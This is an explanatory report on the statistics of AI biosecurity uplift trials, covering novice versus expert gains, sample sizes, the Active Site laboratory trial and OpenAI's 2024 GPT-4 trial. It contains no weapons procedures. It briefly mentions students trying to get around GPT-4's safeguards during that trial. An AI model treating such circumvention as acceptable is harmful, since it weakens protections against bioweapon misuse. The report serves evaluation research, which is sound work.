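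Some comparisons between novices and experts give the same answer on any scale that keeps the results in the same order. If novices go from 5% to 60% and experts go from 30% to 50%, novices gain more on every such scale because their range contains the experts' range. The answer also stays the same if AI helps one group and harms the other. But if novices go from 5% to 15% and experts go from 50% to 65%, novices gain more by the risk ratio and experts gain more in percentage points.

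Ratios of scores are even less reliable, because they depend on how many easy marks the rubric contains. If AI raises a score from 20 to 40, the ratio is 2. If the researchers add ten marks that everybody gets, the scores become 30 and 50, and the ratio falls to 1.67.

This is a problem for thresholds based on ratios. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic's expert trials gave ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below the company's preset threshold of 2. A few more easy marks in the rubric would have lowered the ratio for Opus 4.5 and made it look safer. Anthropic's planning trial of Opus 4 gave a ratio of 2.5, but it used different tasks and rubrics from the expert trial, so the difference between 2.5 and 1.82 doesn't show that experts gain less.

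A threshold in percentage points has the opposite weakness. Gupta and colleagues count an improvement as material only if it covers at least 10% of a measure's range, or 10 percentage points for a probability. Technical experts gave the biological plans written with the model an average chance of about 2.6% of causing mass casualties. The model can't have added more than about 2.6 points, so its effect on this measure couldn't have counted as material even if it had doubled or tripled the chance.

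### The difference between two differences

To show that experts gain more than novices, a trial has to estimate each group's gain and then subtract one from the other:

(experts with AI − experts without) − (novices with AI − novices without)

A difference in AI's effect between novices and experts is called an interaction, and it is harder to estimate than an average effect. In a trial of N people whose scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average effect compares two halves of the sample, so its variance is σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N. The interaction combines four groups of N/4 people, so its variance is 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N. Its standard error is therefore twice as large.

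Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes about four times the sample needed to detect the average effect itself, and detecting an interaction half that size takes about sixteen times. The figures in the table are for an average gain of 0.5 standard deviations, a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power.

| What the trial should detect | Experts' gain | Novices' gain | People needed in total |
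|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain of 0.5 | — | — | about 126 |
| Interaction of 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | about 502 |
| Interaction of 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 | about 2,009 |

Kelly and colleagues also use the fourfold rule. They want researchers to name their subgroups in advance, test the interaction directly, and admit when the sample is too small for subgroup analysis.

Researchers sometimes test each group separately and treat a significant result in one and a null result in the other as proof that the groups differ. The trial by Hong and colleagues shows why this fails. Among controls, people who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.95, p = 0.020). In the LLM arm, the relationship was not significant (odds ratio 1.84, p = 0.075). The two odds ratios are almost the same, and a direct test found no significant difference between them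 (p = 0.90), but someone who saw only the separate p-values might conclude that the LLM had made reasoning ability less important.

The researchers also found no sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit of the LLM (p = 0.27). This is only weak evidence that experience makes no difference, partly because everyone in the trial was a novice and partly because the researchers could test this only on cell culture, since too few people had finished the other tasks.

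In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the gain was 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, so the difference between the gains (the interaction) was 0.63 points. With 25 people in each of the four groups, the standard error of that difference is 0.4 times the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation was 1.1 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to 1.49, which includes zero. With the same standard deviation, a trial would need about 96 people per group for 80% power to detect a true difference of 0.63 points, and more if scores varied more widely.

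A ceiling effect probably doesn't explain the experts' larger gain, since experts would normally reach the ceiling first. But OpenAI gave the experts a version of GPT-4 without safeguards and the students the standard version. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the model, and is poor evidence that experts gain more from the same AI.

### Finding the right difficulty

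Researchers can try to avoid this problem by running a pilot, in which a few people attempt the task before the main trial. Several practitioners consulted for *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommended pilots for catching problems while they are still easy to fix. A small pilot can show that the instructions are confusing or the equipment doesn't work, but it gives a poor estimate of the control success rate. If the true rate is 5%, a pilot with ten people will have no successes about 60% of the time. If it is 20%, the pilot will have one success or none about 38% of the time.

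A pilot needs about 60 people to estimate a 20% success rate to within 10 percentage points, nearly as many as one arm of the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran pilots, but expected far more people to finish than did. They now suggest larger pilots or longer trials. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed using AI agents as pilot participants. Agents could find flaws in a computer task at low cost, but they wouldn't show how often beginners make physical mistakes in the lab, such as dropping a sample.

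Researchers can also make the task easier once the trial has begun. On the second day, Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for moving on from a preliminary exercise because few participants were meeting it. After the trial, but before they knew which results came from which arm, they also lowered the amount of product required for success in the virus-production task. Kelly and colleagues advise against changing measures midway and want researchers who do so to report results under both the old and new measures. Otherwise readers can't tell how much the conclusion depends on the change.

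Using tasks of several difficulties makes it more likely that at least one suits each group, but it takes more of the participants' time and adds statistical tests. If easy tasks measure the novices' gain and hard ones measure the experts', researchers still have to put the two gains on a common scale.

### Partial credit

A pass-or-fail result discards information about how close people came. The table shows how many more people a trial needs if it records only who passed than if it records a perfectly measured score. The figures apply if performance follows a bell curve and the effect of AI is small.

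| Share who pass | Sample needed, compared with a graded score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6× |
| 20% or 80% | 2.0× |
| 5% or 95% | 4.5× |
| 1% or 99% | 14× |

Real scores save less than this because graders disagree and rubrics are imperfect, but the advantage is largest near the floor and the ceiling, where it is most needed.

Zhang and colleagues used partial credit on three tests that asked participants to select every correct statement from a list. Under the normal scoring, someone who finds two of three correct statements gets nothing. They also counted how many additions or removals each answer needed to become correct, which is one in this example. People with LLMs came closer to the right answer on all three tests, at every point where they checked, so the LLMs' advantage didn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring.

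Gupta and colleagues had experts rate the accuracy and completeness of each stage of written plans on 11-point scales, assuming that all earlier stages had succeeded. This kept one bad mistake at the start from pushing every later score to the bottom of the scale. These scores can show where a model helps, but they make a plan with a fatal early mistake look closer to working than it is, so the experts also rated each plan as a whole.

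### Time to completion

Measuring how long people take to finish a task can reveal differences that a ceiling effect hides. If everyone finishes, but people with AI do so in half the time, success rates will be identical despite the large difference in speed. Measuring time helps much less near a floor, because few people finish the task.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with LLMs completed the cell-culture task about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02). This analysis includes people who never finished, because it counts the time each person went without success during the trial. But participants worked on several tasks at once, so an earlier finish may partly reflect which task they chose to do first.

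Speed also doesn't measure quality. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five researchers tried to reproduce the computations behind 20 scientific papers, and working with an AI agent saved them time. The study had no answer key, so nobody could check whether the faster results were correct. All five researchers coauthored the study and may have wanted the agent to do well. Five people were too few to examine whether the agent helped more in some fields than in others.

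### Why early progress need not lead to success

Hong and colleagues set intermediate milestones for each task, but placed them so late that many people never reached them. They then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps in total. A larger share of the LLM arm than of the control arm completed every step except the last one in molecular cloning. A statistical model that combined the steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that the LLM helped people get further.

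Being ahead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because the steps depend on each other. Everyone who completes the fifth step has already completed the fourth, so an early lead tends to recur at each later step.

A hard final step can also shrink or erase an early lead. Suppose 50 of 100 controls reach the last step of a task, compared with 90 of 100 people with AI. If 5% of those who reach it succeed, an average of 2.5 controls and 4.5 people with AI finish, so the 40-point lead shrinks to 2 points. The lead could vanish if the 40 extra people are weaker participants who got through the early steps only with the AI's help and all fail the last one.

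AI can also speed up the wrong work. In the same trial, people with LLMs requested their first materials for the cloning task sooner, but they were about as likely as controls to request the right ones.

Hong and colleagues argue that early progress still matters because people who get further may eventually finish. That is plausible for a determined person with more than eight weeks, but it depends on whether the last step is slow or beyond their ability. Researchers can't determine which from a trial in which few people attempt that step.

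### Whom should a trial test?

For the chemical, biological and radiological tasks, Gupta and colleagues tested people who had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not completed a relevant degree. They argue that people with no training couldn't act on a model's advice, and that people with more training could already plan an attack without it. They also argue that including experts would inflate the measured effect. The opposite seems more likely if experts are that capable, because people who already score near the maximum have little to gain and would lower the average gain.

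The case for testing novices is that there are so many of them. The risk AI adds is roughly the number of people who would attempt an attack multiplied by the percentage points AI adds to their chance of success. Suppose 1,000 novices would attempt an attack, and AI raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. That adds two successful attackers. If five experts would attempt one, and AI raises their rate from 20% to 40%, that adds one. The novices contribute more to the total even though each gains very little. Nobody knows the real numbers, though, and with slightly different ones the experts would contribute more.

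Critics of novice trials argue that experts are closer to dangerous capability. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so a model may help them years before it can help a beginner. If so, a company that waits for novices to succeed will get its warning too late. Some past attackers also had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

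*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, argues that states and other well-resourced groups may gain less from AI in relative terms because they start from a higher level, but that a modest improvement could matter more when they also have specialists and advanced laboratories. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise.

The invented numbers also illustrate why trials have trouble settling this dispute. With 90% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level, a trial needs about 86 people per arm to detect the experts' rise and about 8,500 per arm to detect the novices' rise. Novices are much easier to recruit than experts, but researchers can't recruit thousands per arm. Experts are scarce and expensive, and they differ a lot from one another. A new PhD and a professor with twenty years in virology may both count as experts. *Harmonizing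 AI Safety Thresholds* describes Anthropic as the only company currently running expert trials in biology, and notes that outsiders can't replicate them.

People with some laboratory training but no specialist expertise may be the best compromise. They are easier to recruit than experts and less likely than beginners to fail regardless of the help they get. They also resemble the people with basic technical backgrounds described in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. But a result for this group wouldn't rule out a small gain among a very large number of novices, or a dangerous gain among a few experts.

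## Why did the largest laboratory trial find no significant difference?

In the Active Site trial, the largest public experiment on whether LLMs help novices do laboratory biology, 4 of 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 people with only the internet. With nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Some readers took the result as confirmation that hands-on skill, which is hard to teach in words, keeps novices from doing such work. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, others concluded only that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. Both groups may have been explaining a lack of effect that the trial hadn't established.

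### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited novices around Boston and ran the trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours). Participants chose morning or afternoon sessions, and the statistician randomised them within each group so that both arms would fit in the building. The arms worked in separate rooms.

All participants had safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques or how to use the equipment. They received a goal for each task and had to find a method themselves, then pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, but could not study at home.

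The trial had five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring a quantity of RNA. Together the tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used unrelated, low-risk materials for each one, so nobody did the whole process. Participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production. The RNA task opened only at session 23, which left less than half of the trial to complete it.

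At the start, the AI arm could use models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, in addition to everything the controls could use. Two couriers who knew which arm each participant was in collected the samples. The staff who tested the samples received them in batches that mixed both arms, so they could not guess a sample's arm from when it arrived. The researchers registered the trial publicly before it began, and registered the detailed analysis plan during the trial, before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which arm.

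The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, funded the trial along with two charities, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, though the paper states that funders had no authority over the design.

### What the researchers expected

Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations to guess the success rate for each core task, then combined the guesses into an expected rate of completing all three, which was the primary endpoint.

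| Task | Controls, expected | Controls, actual | AI arm, expected | AI arm, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

If success at one task were unrelated to success at the others, the expected rate of success at all three for controls would be 0.53 × 0.585 × 0.42, or 13%. The researchers assumed that people who were good at cell culture would also tend to be good at virus production, with a correlation of 0.4, which raises the rate to 18.8%. (The same calculation gives about 39% for the AI arm, a point below the figure in the paper.) They planned for 75 people per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference between the two expected rates. They aimed for 160 people in total to allow for drop-outs and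 enrolled 153.

The researchers predicted the control group's completion rate in cell culture almost exactly, although the paper describes the actual rate as much higher than anticipated. The plan failed because controls completed the other two tasks less than a third as often as expected. The researchers were also wrong about where the LLMs would help. The AI arm finished slightly behind in cloning, where they had expected the largest gain (27 percentage points), and 14 points ahead in cell culture, where they had expected the smallest (5 points).

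The same people tended to succeed at both hard tasks, which raised the overall rate. Five of the nine controls who produced the virus also completed the cloning task, compared with 18% of all controls. The primary endpoint therefore depended largely on how many unusually capable people happened to be in each arm. Random assignment balances such people on average, but an uneven split is quite likely when there are only a handful.

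Outside forecasters made similar mistakes. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for the Forecasting Research Institute before the results were known. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast for all three tasks | Controls | AI arm |
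|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

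The trial would have been too small even if the forecasters had been right. It had enough participants only for the researchers' own, more optimistic guess. By the standard formula, an experiment of this size has about 77% power to detect a rise from 12% to 27%, and about 45% power to detect the rise from 8% to 16% that the superforecasters predicted.

### What nine successes can show

The one-sided p-value for the primary endpoint was 0.759. If the LLMs had made no difference, each of the nine successes would have been about equally likely to fall in either arm, and the AI arm would have had at least four of them about 75% of the time. With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed 13, a success rate of 17%, for a significant result.

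The more useful question is which effects the data rule out. The observed risk difference is 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 points. Its standard error is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) = 0.038, or 3.8 points

An approximate 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −8.8 to +6.1 points. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to rare outcomes, which gives −9.9 to +6.9. Both intervals exclude the planned gain of 21.6 points, the 15-point gap between the forecasters' two medians, and the superforecasters' 8 points.

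The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the LLMs might have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. The rise assumed in the trial's plan, from 18.8% to 40.4%, is a ratio of 2.15, and the forecasters' ratio was 2.25. Both are inside the interval. The data therefore rule out the expected effect when it is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured as a ratio.

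These intervals are compatible because doubling a low success rate adds only a few percentage points. The trial also left the control success rate uncertain, since 5 successes out of 76 are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. For example, true rates of 4% for controls and 9% with AI would fit both intervals, with a difference of 5 points and a ratio of 2.25.

It is therefore fair to conclude that mid-2025 LLMs did not enable large numbers of novices to complete these tasks in eight weeks. They probably added at most about seven successes per hundred people. They may still have had an effect, and it may have been large in relative terms.

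Hong and colleagues later calculated the trial's power, given how few controls succeeded. They put it at 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. At the observed control rate, these odds ratios correspond to success rates with AI of about 12% and 17%. These power estimates may be too high, because a calculation based on Fisher's exact test, which the trial used, gives only about 23% and 58%. A trial would need about 440 people per arm, nearly six times as many as Active Site had, to have 90% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 at this control rate.

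Hong and colleagues calculated power after the trial, but they took only the control success rate from the data and chose the effect sizes separately, so their figures are informative about the trial's design. Some statisticians distrust power calculations made after a trial, and they are right to when researchers use the observed effect, because the result then only restates the p-value.

### Results for the single tasks

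The researchers also compared the arms on each task separately. The AI arm did better on four of the five.

| Task | Difference in success rate (95% interval) | Risk ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | +4.2 points (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 | 0.192 |
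| RNA measurement | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 | 0.290 |

Cell culture gives the best evidence of uplift, with 53 successes in the AI arm and 42 in the control arm. One more success in the AI arm would have lowered the p-value to about 0.04, so it matters little which side of 0.05 it fell on. The interval is consistent with anything from practically no benefit to a large one.

The AI arm also succeeded sooner, with half of its participants completing cell culture by day 31, compared with day 45 for the controls. Among those who succeeded, the median number of attempts was three with AI and four without. On the warm-up task, the medians were five with AI and eight without. One test found that the AI arm also finished the warm-up significantly faster (p = 0.016), but a comparison of average times over the whole trial found no significant difference (p = 0.36). The second p-value is higher partly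 because that test is two-sided. The test is also more affected by people who took very long or never finished.

The LLM users were ahead on 21 of the 22 procedural steps, but this count was exploratory and depends on how the researchers divided up the work. The results were weaker on the four milestones the researchers had registered in advance. The AI arm was ahead on three, none significantly, and ten people in each arm reached the fourth, which was in virus production. When the researchers later divided virus production into steps, they used a lower threshold for the same measurement, and the AI arm led at that threshold.

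### Counting only people who kept attending

Among the 128 participants who attended regularly, 51 of 64 people with LLMs succeeded at cell culture (79.7%), compared with 40 of 64 controls (62.5%). The difference was significant (p = 0.025). The result for the primary endpoint hardly changed.

The AI arm had 11 more successes than the controls in both analyses, 53 against 42 in the full trial and 51 against 40 among regular attenders. The p-value fell because the second analysis left out 25 people, 21 of whom had failed at cell culture. Whether the LLMs had a significant effect on this task therefore depends on whether dropouts should count as failures.

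Counting the participants who dropped out is safer, because excluding them loses some of the protection of random assignment. The numbers who left each arm were similar (13 and 12), which is reassuring, but the kinds of people who left may have differed between arms.

The definition of a regular attender also depended slightly on success, because anyone who completed all five tasks qualified regardless of attendance. At most nine people could have qualified this way, so it probably made little difference. The researchers planned this analysis in advance and had a blinded committee decide whom to include, so they weren't searching for a significant result. The analysis estimates how much the LLMs helped people who stuck with the programme, which is reasonable to ask about a determined novice, but it requires an assumption that the main analysis doesn't.

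### Pooling the five tasks

Hong and colleagues also tried to extract more information from the data by fitting one statistical model to all the tasks. In the model, each person has a general skill level and each task has its own difficulty. They also assumed that the LLMs' effects on different tasks are similar, so the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on data from the other tasks.

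For the core tasks, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is in that interval. The AI arm did slightly worse than the controls at completing all three core tasks, so the estimate is above 1 only because of the borrowed information. For a new task of the same general kind, the model predicts a ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It gives an 85.5% probability that the LLMs help at all on such a task.

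This is probably the best estimate of the average effect, and much more plausible than the raw estimate that LLMs reduce success by a fifth. But it deserves less weight than a result from the registered analysis, because the researchers devised the model after the trial, once they knew there were too few successes on the primary endpoint. They fitted four versions and chose one by how well it predicted data left out of the fit. That comparison strongly favoured versions that allowed for individual skill, but barely distinguished the chosen version from one that did not pool the tasks.

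Five tasks are also a small sample for predicting the effect on a sixth, especially when the researchers didn't pick them at random. And the assumption that the effects are similar across tasks may be wrong. According to the paper, the LLMs gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often gave wrong answers about which DNA pieces and materials to use for cloning. If LLMs help a lot with one kind of work and not at all with another, the average effect won't be accurate for either.

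The upper limit of 2.62 is also easy to misread, partly because the primary endpoint happens to have the same upper limit. In the pooled analysis, 2.62 is the limit for one typical task. Gains can multiply over a sequence of tasks, so a ratio of 1.42 on each of three unrelated tasks would become a ratio of 2.9 for completing all three.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, gives a best estimate of between 0.69 and 2.4 times for the average novice's uplift. That range comes from the pooled model. The registered comparison gave a much wider interval, 0.24 to 2.62, so readers of the summary could easily think the randomised result was more precise than it was.

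### Changes made before the arms were revealed

Hong and colleagues made two changes that affected the main result. One was to switch from the z-test they had registered to Fisher's exact test. The z-test relies on the bell curve and works badly when successes are rare. They made the switch before unblinding, when they could see that few people were succeeding but not which arm those people were in.

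Switching from the z-test to Fisher's test did not affect the conclusion about the primary endpoint, for which the z-test would have given a p-value of about 0.64. The switch may have mattered for cell culture, because the simplest form of the z-test gives a p-value of about 0.042 for that task, which would have let the researchers report significant uplift. With a common correction for small samples, the z-test gives 0.059, the same as Fisher's test. Researchers seeking a significant result would be unlikely to make this change, and these researchers made it while blinded.

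The researchers' other change was to cut the virus-production threshold to a fifth of the original. Participants had received only small volumes of one of the starting materials, and the new threshold matched what the staff could achieve under the same conditions. The researchers chose it without knowing which participants were in which arm, so they could not have picked it to favour one arm. A lower threshold can only add successes, so the primary endpoint would have had nine successes or fewer under the original threshold, and the trial would have been even less informative.

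The tests were one-sided from the start. This makes sense for a trial about dangerous help, but it meant the tests could not have shown that LLMs made novices significantly worse, even if the AI arm had failed completely. One-sided p-values are also about half as large as the two-sided ones most readers are used to. For cell culture, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.05, the usual significance threshold, among regular attenders and about 0.12 among all participants. The researchers did not adjust the p-values for the number of outcomes they tested.

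### Where the cloning task went wrong

The trial's most surprising result was in molecular cloning, where the researchers had expected LLMs to help most. Rodriguez and colleagues' November 2026 reanalysis of the AI arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks explains much of what happened.

Before doing any cloning, participants had to work out which pieces of DNA to join and which method to use. This part needs no manual skill, so an LLM should be good at it. In the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials and 56 of those asked for the correct ones, but only 12 produced the right result. This suggested that most people knew what to do but failed at the lab work.

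But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had tried in their last attempt.

| Stage of the cloning task, AI arm | People |
|---|---|
| In the arm | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
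| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had an approach that could not have worked, and 17 failed despite a workable one. The LLMs had often given bad advice about which approach to choose. A lack of hands-on skill was clearly one barrier, given the 17 failures with a workable approach, but the other 31 suggest it was not the only one.

Rodriguez and colleagues calculate that the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) under the original coding. The 41% may overstate how well everyone in the arm would have done with a better LLM, because participants were not randomly assigned to a workable approach. Those who found one despite poor advice were probably more careful or better at biology, and may also have been better at lab work. If the other 31 had received correct advice and succeeded at the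 same rate, about 13 more would have succeeded, raising the arm's success rate from 16% to 32%. If they had succeeded half as often, it would have risen to about 24%.

The 41% is probably also too high because the researchers classified participants by their last attempt. Everyone who succeeded must have used a workable approach, but someone who started with a workable approach, failed because of a mistake at the bench and then switched to a wrong one would count as having chosen badly. Some failures of manual skill may therefore appear in the table as failures of planning.

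Comparing the 41% with the same figure for controls wouldn't solve the problem, because an LLM may help weaker participants get through the planning. Randomisation protects only the comparison of everyone assigned to each arm, 12 of 77 against 14 of 76.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is good evidence that the advice has improved, which makes greater uplift in a new trial more likely. It doesn't show how much greater the uplift would be, because a novice still has to ask for the advice, follow it and do the work by hand.

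A repeat of the trial would detect only a large improvement. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of the AI arm would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. If 6.6% of controls still succeeded, researchers would need about 700 people per arm for 90% power to detect a rise to 11%. The essay published by METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of what a future trial might find. A trial as large as the first would have roughly 80% power to detect a gain of that size.

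## How should a trial with many outcomes be tested?

The Active Site trial had one primary endpoint, but its researchers also compared the arms on single tasks, milestones, procedural steps and speed. Most uplift trials measure several outcomes, and each additional comparison raises the chance of getting a significant result by luck. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. The standard corrections for it make real effects harder to detect, which led to a public dispute in 2024 over whether OpenAI had found a significant benefit from GPT-4 and then explained it away.

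### How false positives add up

Suppose an LLM has no effect on any of ten outcomes, and researchers test each one at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of producing no false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten produce none is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The chance of at least one is 23% with five tests and 92% with fifty.

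The chance of a false positive is usually lower in a real trial because outcomes measured on the same people tend to rise and fall together. If ten outcomes were perfect copies of one another, they would amount to a single test, with a 5% chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With five tests and a threshold of 0.05, each test needs a p-value of 0.01 or less. This works no matter how the outcomes are related, because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test (5 × 1% = 5%).

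The Holm procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and tests each against a looser threshold than the last. With five outcomes, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 ÷ 5, the next at most 0.05 ÷ 4, and so on until one fails. Like Bonferroni, Holm limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. Any result that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm, and *Bonferroni-Holm and permutation tests to compare health data* describes Holm as uniformly more powerful.

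The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It compares the smallest of five p-values with one fifth of 0.05, the second smallest with two fifths, and so on. The result with the largest p-value that passes counts as significant, as do all results with smaller p-values. This limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

The table applies all three to an invented trial with five outcomes.

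| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Significant results** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Without any correction, four results would be significant. So the same data support one, two, three or four findings, depending on the method.

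### What a correction costs

Suppose a trial has 25 people per arm and AI truly raises scores by 0.8 standard deviations. The expected result is then 2.83 standard errors above zero. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a result at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which gives about 81% power. With ten tests, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each to 0.5% and raises the requirement to 2.81 standard errors. That is almost exactly the expected result, so power for this outcome falls to about 51%. With fifty tests, power would be about 32%.

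Researchers can restore the power by recruiting more people. For 80% power, a trial with ten tests needs about 42 people per arm instead of 25. But if the number of participants is fixed, a stricter threshold against false positives always leads to more false negatives.

### OpenAI's GPT-4 trial

OpenAI published its trial in January 2024. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five research questions in random order, one for each stage OpenAI identifies in making a biological threat (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release). They had five hours, and the median participant needed about three.

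Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions and the scoring rubrics. One outside expert scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, a second expert confirmed the scores, and a model checked them again.

| Metric | Experts' gain with GPT-4 | Students' gain with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, out of 10 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness, out of 10 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
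| Innovation, out of 10 | No clear trend | No clear trend |
| Time taken | No evidence of a change | No evidence of a change |
| Self-rated difficulty | No significant change | No significant change |

The gains in completeness may partly reflect writing style, since chatbots produce long answers and people searching the web don't always write down every detail they find. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 were about as accurate as experts without it.

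The experts used a research version of GPT-4 without safeguards, while the students used the standard version. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. Some students also spent considerable time trying to get around the safeguards. A single average over all 100 people would therefore describe neither version of the model.

For the main analysis, OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests on each metric, for each task and each group, and applied a Bonferroni correction. None of the differences was significant, and a Mann–Whitney rank test gave the same result. According to a footnote, however, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested only that difference and made no correction. This probably refers to the experts, whose gain was much larger.

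The company doesn't state how many tests it corrected for. Five metrics, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, but it may have corrected for fewer. The number matters a lot, as these figures show for a one-sided t-test with 25 people per arm.

| Tests covered by the correction | Number | Threshold | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total accuracy, one group | 1 | 5% | 0.47 standard deviations |
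| Total accuracy, both groups | 2 | 2.5% | 0.57 |
| Accuracy on each task, both groups | 10 | 0.5% | 0.76 |
| Every metric on each task, both groups | 50 | 0.1% | 0.92 |

### Was the correction a mistake?

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the trial should not have used a Bonferroni correction. In his view, the correction is meant for cases where a scientist runs many unrelated tests and reports the one that worked, whereas this trial had one obvious question, whether an LLM makes people more accurate. He would have combined the accuracy scores and run a single test. He thought the company had probably made an honest mistake, but one that understated the danger.

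Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, partly support this view. They accept that researchers can reasonably skip a formal correction when a few closely related tests address one focused question and the researchers report every result with equal emphasis. The five accuracy tests nearly fit that description. They also argue that Bonferroni makes sense only if real effects are very unlikely and false positives are far worse than false negatives.

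But some of Marcus's own arguments show why researchers correct for multiple comparisons. He points out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and that five coin tosses all come up heads only one time in 32. The tasks aren't independent, though, because the same 50 people did all of them. If the AI arm happened to get more of the talented experts, it would tend to lead on every task. If the results on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the AI arm would lead on all five about one time in six even if GPT-4 made no difference.

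He also singles out the formulation task, on which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of 25 without it. He reads this as a fourfold increase in the chance of success. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17 for this comparison, without correcting for the fact that he chose it from several after seeing the results.

A combined test might not have given a clear answer either. OpenAI also counted the tasks on which each expert reached a high score, and tested the totals. The experts with GPT-4 did better, with what the company calls moderately large effect sizes, but the difference was not statistically significant. Counting only high scores discards information, so this doesn't refute the result for average accuracy. But Marcus quotes a friend who predicted a "massively significant" combined effect, and the test of totals makes that prediction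 look too confident.

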